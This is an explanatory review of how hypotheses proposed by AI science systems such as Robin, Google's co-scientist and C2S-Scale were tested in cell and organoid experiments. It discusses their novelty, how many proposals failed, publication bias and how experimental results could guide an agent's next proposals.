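Several groups have tested hypotheses from language-model systems in the laboratory, mostly in cultured human cells or microbes. Each published study includes at least one proposal that worked. However, people made many of the choices in these studies, and it is often unclear how many other proposals failed.

### Robin and macular degeneration

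Robin, a system from the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse, starts with only the name of a disease. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, in which the centre of the retina slowly deteriorates. Its literature agents reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms. The top-ranked strategy was to improve phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells that swallows the worn-out tips of the eye's light-sensing cells. After a second search of about 400 papers, Robin listed 30 drugs that might make RPE cells swallow more.

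The researchers tested the top five drugs. They gave cells from a standard RPE line either a drug or only its solvent, DMSO, for an hour, then added particles that glow once a cell has swallowed them. Three hours later they measured the glow, excluding dead cells and recording at least 4,000 events per well. Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased phagocytosis.

Robin then recommended RNA sequencing to see how Y-27632 affects gene expression. Its analysis agent, Finch, compared treated with untreated cells across six samples. The gene ABCA1 was three times as active in the treated cells (adjusted p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸³). ABCA1 encodes a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of the cell. Finch ran the analysis eight times, and the same genes appeared in more than half of the runs.

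Such a small p-value from six samples depends on DESeq2's model of the noise. The result is good evidence that Y-27632 raised ABCA1 in this cell line, but neither the p-value nor the repeated analysis shows that the same would happen in another person's cells. The role of ABCA1 is also unclear. The extra pumps might help cells swallow more, or cells might make them to remove the extra fat they swallow. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that any treatment that increases phagocytosis might cause the same changes in expression.

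Robin used the first results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. Finch's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis compared with DMSO, but a human analysis of the same data found only a 1.75-fold increase. A later summary, *Put the lab in the loop*, gives Robin's figure as 1.89-fold. All three figures show an increase, but its size depended heavily on how the same experiment was analyzed.

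Ripasudil also outperformed Y-27632, but the researchers used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. They say a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer treatment.

In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) describe the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven, but the preprint shows a more mixed division of labour between humans and AI.

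| Step | Robin | People |
|---|---|---|
| Assay | Proposed feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells | Used particles made from *E. coli*, which were easier to obtain |
| Drugs | Proposed and ranked candidates | Compared sample pairs to set the ranking criteria, then chose how many to test and at what dose |
| RNA sequencing | Proposed the experiment and analysed the gene counts | Did the experiment and matched the reads to genes |
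| Data analysis | Wrote and ran the code | Wrote the detailed prompts that Finch needed |

The change of particle matters most because RPE cells use particular receptors to recognise fragments of light-sensing cells, so a drug might increase uptake of bacterial particles without having the same effect in the eye. When *Nature* published the work in May 2026, Rodriques and colleagues updated their page to report validation in primary human RPE cells, which reduces dependence on one cell line. They also described a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock. Nature Asia reports that any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

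### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's co-scientist, the system of debating and ranking agents built on Gemini 2.0, has produced hypotheses for three laboratory studies. In one, scientists looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. They chose candidates from the system's list, and some of these inhibited leukaemia cells in culture. This is a useful first screen, but many drugs can do this, and a treatment must also spare healthy blood cells at the same dose.

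The liver study is more informative because it measured gene expression and included proposals from a human expert. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for drugs that prevent scar tissue from building up in the liver. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery that took humans* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Gary Peltz of Stanford gave the system a single, carefully prepared prompt. The prompt specified the research area (chemical changes that alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence) and the method (tests on the group's liver organoids).

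The co-scientist proposed three targets: HDAC enzymes, the enzyme DNMT1 and the protein BRD4. For comparison, Peltz chose two targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

The organoids are small clusters of several types of human liver cell, grown from stem cells. The researchers had engineered them so that cells expressing the collagen gene COL1A1 glowed. They treated some organoids with TGFβ, a protein that triggers scarring, either alone or with a drug, and kept others in normal medium. The main drug comparisons used at least three batches and more than 30 organoids per treatment.

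| Target | Chosen by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-scientist | Vorinostat blocked fibrosis |
| BRD4 | Co-scientist | All three drugs tested blocked fibrosis |
| DNMT1 | Co-scientist | No reduction in fibrosis, and the drug was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No reduction |

A drug that blocks the TGFβ receptor also worked, as expected. This makes the negative results more meaningful, because the assay could clearly detect an effective drug.

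A drug could dim the glow just by disrupting COL1A1 expression, so Guan and colleagues checked the result in other ways. Staining showed that the organoids contained less collagen. The researchers also profiled 613,826 cells from 14 treatments using single-cell RNA sequencing, which the co-scientist had also recommended. Vorinostat and the BRD4 inhibitor both prevented the usual increase in myofibroblasts, the cells that produce scar tissue. The shift in cell types was not a confounder here, because it was part of the effect the researchers wanted to find.

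They also measured how tightly the cells packed their DNA, which affects the genes a cell can use. TGFβ altered this measure for 636 genes. Vorinostat reduced the number of altered genes by 91% and the BRD4 inhibitor by 43%, which supports the co-scientist's idea that such changes contribute to fibrosis. The result does not show that these changes are the main cause, because both drugs affect many genes.

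Two of the co-scientist's three targets succeeded and neither of Peltz's two did, but this comparison is too small to establish much. If exactly two of the five targets were effective and the five had been split at random, both effective targets would fall among the co-scientist's three 30% of the time. Researchers also added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, whereas most patients already have scars. Peltz told Dolan that his laboratory was testing vorinostat on established fibrosis. The organoids also lack immune cells, which are important in liver disease.

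In the bacterial study, the experiment came before the hypothesis. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with help from viruses called phages. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but no tails, yet identical cf-PICIs appear in different species. Their laboratory had already found that the heads leave the cell without tails and then attach to tails from different phages.

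Levey explains in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the researchers chose this question because they already knew the answer, whereas new hypotheses might take years to validate. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene* that the top hypothesis of the five they assessed matched the unpublished result. Penadés says in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* that the output left out much of the paper, including how the heads obtain their tails. But it suggested studying two proteins, the adapter and the connector, that the laboratory had already identified as important.

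This was a real test of prediction because the result was unpublished and could serve as a hidden answer. But it covered only one question, and the people who wrote the question knew the answer, which could have influenced the background they supplied. The co-scientist also suggested that cf-PICIs might spread by direct contact between bacteria. The laboratory did not know whether they do and has started experiments to find out, so this suggestion is a better test of whether the co-scientist can find something new.

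### C2S-Scale and interferon

C2S-Scale is a 27-billion-parameter language model that reads a cell's gene expression as text listing the names of the most active genes first. It is a predictive model that people direct, not an agent that plans its own research. Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* reports that researchers asked it for a drug that would help the immune system find tumours, but only under a specific condition.

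Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, which lets immune cells detect cancer. The signalling protein interferon increases this process, called antigen presentation. The researchers wanted a drug that would amplify a weak interferon signal but do little without one. They had the model predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without that signal and looked for the largest difference. The model identified silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2, as a candidate.

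*Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* reports that experiments confirmed the prediction in human cell types absent from the training data. The experiment needed four groups because the claim concerned a combination. According to Weights & Biases' *Google DeepMind's Gemma-Based Model Uncovers a New Cancer Therapy Pathway*, silmitasertib alone had no significant effect and low-dose interferon alone had a modest one. Google reports an increase of roughly 50% with both.

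A constructed example shows how to analyse such a result. Suppose antigen presentation is 100 in untreated cells, 100 with the drug, 110 with interferon and 150 with both. The interaction is

150 − 100 − 110 + 100 = 40.

If the two effects were additive, the interaction would be zero. Comparing only untreated cells with cells given both treatments would show an increase of 50, but not whether the drug contributed to it.

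This is strong evidence for the conditional effect in those cells, but weaker evidence that the model can explain why the effect occurs, because the experiment tested only the prediction. The experiment does not show whether patients' immune cells would attack their tumours more effectively.

### Yeast experiments and laboratory protocols

Ross King's group, which built the robot scientists Adam and Eve, has added language models and automated reasoning to Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes the resulting closed-loop laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The researchers gave the system information about brewer's yeast, including its genome, its metabolism and the findings of earlier studies. The system proposes questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and uses them to refine its hypotheses.

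One of its findings was that spermine slowed yeast growth more when glutamate was present. The study mainly measured growth and small molecules, not RNA. Yeast suits this work because it grows quickly and robots can handle many cultures, but a claim about gene regulation in yeast may not hold in human T cells, which are much harder to culture.

Biomni, a general biomedical agent from the Stanford group behind POPPER, reached the laboratory differently, by writing step-by-step instructions that scientists successfully followed. These included instructions for molecular cloning, the routine task of copying a piece of DNA inside bacteria. In a separate test, Biomni cleaned and analysed hundreds of files from wearable devices and generated hypotheses. Ling (2026) describes this work in *Meet Biomni*, which reports on the agent's publication in *Science* in July 2026.

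The cloning work shows that Biomni can write a usable protocol. It should not count as validating a hypothesis, because a successful cloning experiment produces the intended DNA whether or not any hypothesis about that DNA is true.

### What earlier papers already contained

Critics have argued that several of these discoveries were already in the literature. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) relays two such objections to the co-scientist. One is that the system had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team that contained a version of the cf-PICI hypothesis. The other is that researchers had already studied the proposed liver drugs for fibrosis.

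The first objection makes the cf-PICI result less impressive but does not fully explain it. Biologists already knew that cf-PICIs need tails from phages. The unpublished work showed that one kind of head can use tails from phages that infect different species, and it showed how the head obtains them. The co-scientist predicted the first finding but not how the head obtains the tails. Dolan reports that other leading models failed to produce the same hypothesis. If those models received the same background material, their failure suggests that the answer was not obvious from the literature.

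The second objection is largely correct for vorinostat. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it for liver fibrosis, but they also cite studies in which it suppressed scar-forming cells in culture and reduced fibrosis in rodents. Peltz replies in Dolan's article that such work was very rare. Of more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, he found seven that mentioned vorinostat and only two that directly tested it. The hypothesis was therefore not new, but it was useful for the co-scientist to retrieve a neglected idea and for Guan and colleagues to add evidence from human cells.

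Robin's proposal was also close to earlier work. Ghareeb and colleagues found that Robin's literature search included a paper in which Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in RPE cells from human donors. Researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. *Liposome Encapsulation Enhances Ripasudil Therapeutic Efficacy Against Proliferative Vitreoretinal Diseases* describes a separate drug screen that identified ripasudil as a way to stop RPE cells from turning into scar-forming cells. *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* later found that ripasudil reduced the expression of genes involved in that change.

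Ghareeb and colleagues claim more narrowly that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration because of their effect on phagocytosis. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team accepts that this was not a "move-37" moment, comparable to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. Andrew White, one of the team's leaders, adds that people can debate how obvious the idea was, but what matters is whether it helps patients.

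White is right about the medical value of the idea. Novelty still matters for evaluating the system, because retrieving known ideas is weak evidence that it can find new ones. KL001 may be better evidence of novelty than ripasudil, since Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to increase RPE phagocytosis through the daily clock.

### How many proposals failed

A success is easier to interpret if we know how many proposals the researchers tested. The published accounts give this information unevenly.

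| Study | Candidates considered | Tested in the laboratory | Reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 30 drugs in the first round | 15 or 20 treatments | Y-27632, ripasudil and KL001 |
| Co-scientist, liver | 3 targets | 3 targets | 2 targets |
| Co-scientist, bacteria | 5 hypotheses | 1 matched an existing result | 1 hypothesis |
| C2S-Scale | More than 4,000 drugs, by computer | Silmitasertib | Silmitasertib |

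Robin's treatment total is uncertain because accounts differ. The preprint describes five treatments in the first round and ten in the second, but Rodriques and colleagues say the first round had ten. The preprint's list of doses supports the higher figure, because it contains 21 compounds, two of which the researchers used together, making 20 treatments.

Robin's three successes out of 20 give a rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. For the liver study, two out of three gives an interval of 9% to 99%. These figures are also weak evidence of how well the systems choose drugs, because we do not know how often a randomly chosen drug would succeed in the same assay. If 10% of randomly chosen drugs increased the uptake of particles, Robin's 15% would be unremarkable. A study could measure how well the systems choose by also testing random drugs and drugs chosen by experts,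 without telling the person running the assay which were which.

Multiple testing is also a problem in laboratory experiments. Testing twenty ineffective drugs independently, each at the 5% level, gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The ripasudil result is more credible because Y-27632, which blocks the same enzyme, had a similar effect. None of the other reported successes supports KL001 in this way, so it needs independent replication more.

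A more serious gap is that studies in which every proposal fails may never be published. Suppose 50 laboratories each test one agent's hypothesis and 10% of the hypotheses are true. If only the successful laboratories publish, readers will see about five confirmed hypotheses and none of the roughly 45 failures. The published studies do include some failures, such as the DNMT1 inhibitor, but readers cannot tell from them how many unpublished projects had no successes.

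The research teams have not claimed that every proposal works. Peltz told Dolan that people who know the field must evaluate a system's output, and the Robin and co-scientist teams say that a scientist should remain involved. Expert oversight is sensible, but it doesn't answer the objection about missing failures, because expert selection also hides the proposals experts reject.

Ghareeb and colleagues published Robin's hypotheses for ten other diseases along with the preprint, before anyone in the study had tested them. Independent laboratories could run a better test by trying a random sample of these hypotheses and reporting every result. They could do the same with GPT-Rosalind's untested leads from the mouse brain.

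### What an experiment adds to a statistical verdict

If an agent proposed 1,000 regulators of IL-2 and 100 were correct, POPPER would accept about 58 true claims and 74 false ones, given its measured power and false-positive rate. If a laboratory then tested all 132 by silencing each gene in T cells, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 46 true claims and four false ones would pass on average. The share of accepted claims that are true would rise from 44% to about 93%.

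The improvement is this large because gene-silencing experiments are prone to different errors than analyses of stored data. Confounded claims that passed one correlation test would probably pass a second.

Evidence from a held-out cohort falls between these two kinds. OpenScientist (*Nature Medicine*, November 2026) underwent this kind of test, and the Kosmos team made similar checks on new data. An association that recurs in a second cohort is less likely to come from chance or selective analysis, but anything that confounds the first cohort can also confound the second.

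An experiment can also succeed without establishing the main hypothesis. The hypothesis is that ripasudil treats dry macular degeneration, but the experiment shows only that it increases phagocytosis, the uptake of particles, in cultured cells. The drug could pass this test and still fail in patients, perhaps because it does not increase uptake of the right material or because poor phagocytosis is not what damages their retinas. Even when a randomised experiment ensures that the treatment caused the result, somebody still has to check that the result bears on the claim, which is POPPER's implication condition in another form.

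### Using results to choose the next experiment

Robin's second round shows how experimental results can improve the next set of proposals. After Y-27632 succeeded, Robin suggested ripasudil, which acts on the same enzyme and is already approved for use in the eye. This was a sensible choice, though a pharmacologist might have made it too. To measure how much the data improved Robin's proposals, researchers could also ask it for second-round proposals without showing it the first results, then test both sets. They could also give it false results and check whether its proposals change accordingly.

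Results should change an agent's confidence in explanations as well as in drugs. For example, Y-27632 may increase phagocytosis partly by raising ABCA1, or ABCA1 may rise because the cells have swallowed more. Researchers could test this by disabling ABCA1 before adding Y-27632. The drug should then increase phagocytosis less than usual if the first explanation is right, and about as much as usual if the second is right.

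Suppose an agent initially gives the first explanation a probability of 30%. It expects to see a smaller effect 80% of the time if that explanation is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. After observing a smaller effect, its new probability should be

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.77.

If the drug's effect is unchanged, the probability should fall to about 9%. The experiment is worth doing because either result would change what the agent investigates next. Sequencing the same treated cells again might estimate ABCA1's increase more precisely, but both explanations predict that increase.

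The agent should write down its predictions before it sees the result. Otherwise, it can revise the hypothesis to fit any result. It also needs data on whether the experiment worked, for example whether the guide RNA disabled ABCA1. The liver study's positive control provides this kind of data, and an agent should record it with the main result of each experiment.

The same record should include failed proposals. An agent given only successes might keep proposing DNMT1 inhibitors for fibrosis, because the papers that suggested them are still in its search results. A closed-loop laboratory like the one at Chalmers can record each failure automatically. The agent should interpret a failure narrowly at first, since one toxic compound does not rule out every way of blocking DNMT1. Several failures with different compounds would justify moving to another target.

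The six samples that suggested a role for ABCA1 cannot also confirm it, so the next test needs new cells, preferably from several donors, and an analysis fixed in advance. It should also use ripasudil, because the RNA experiment used only Y-27632 and nobody has shown that the two drugs have the same effect on ABCA1.
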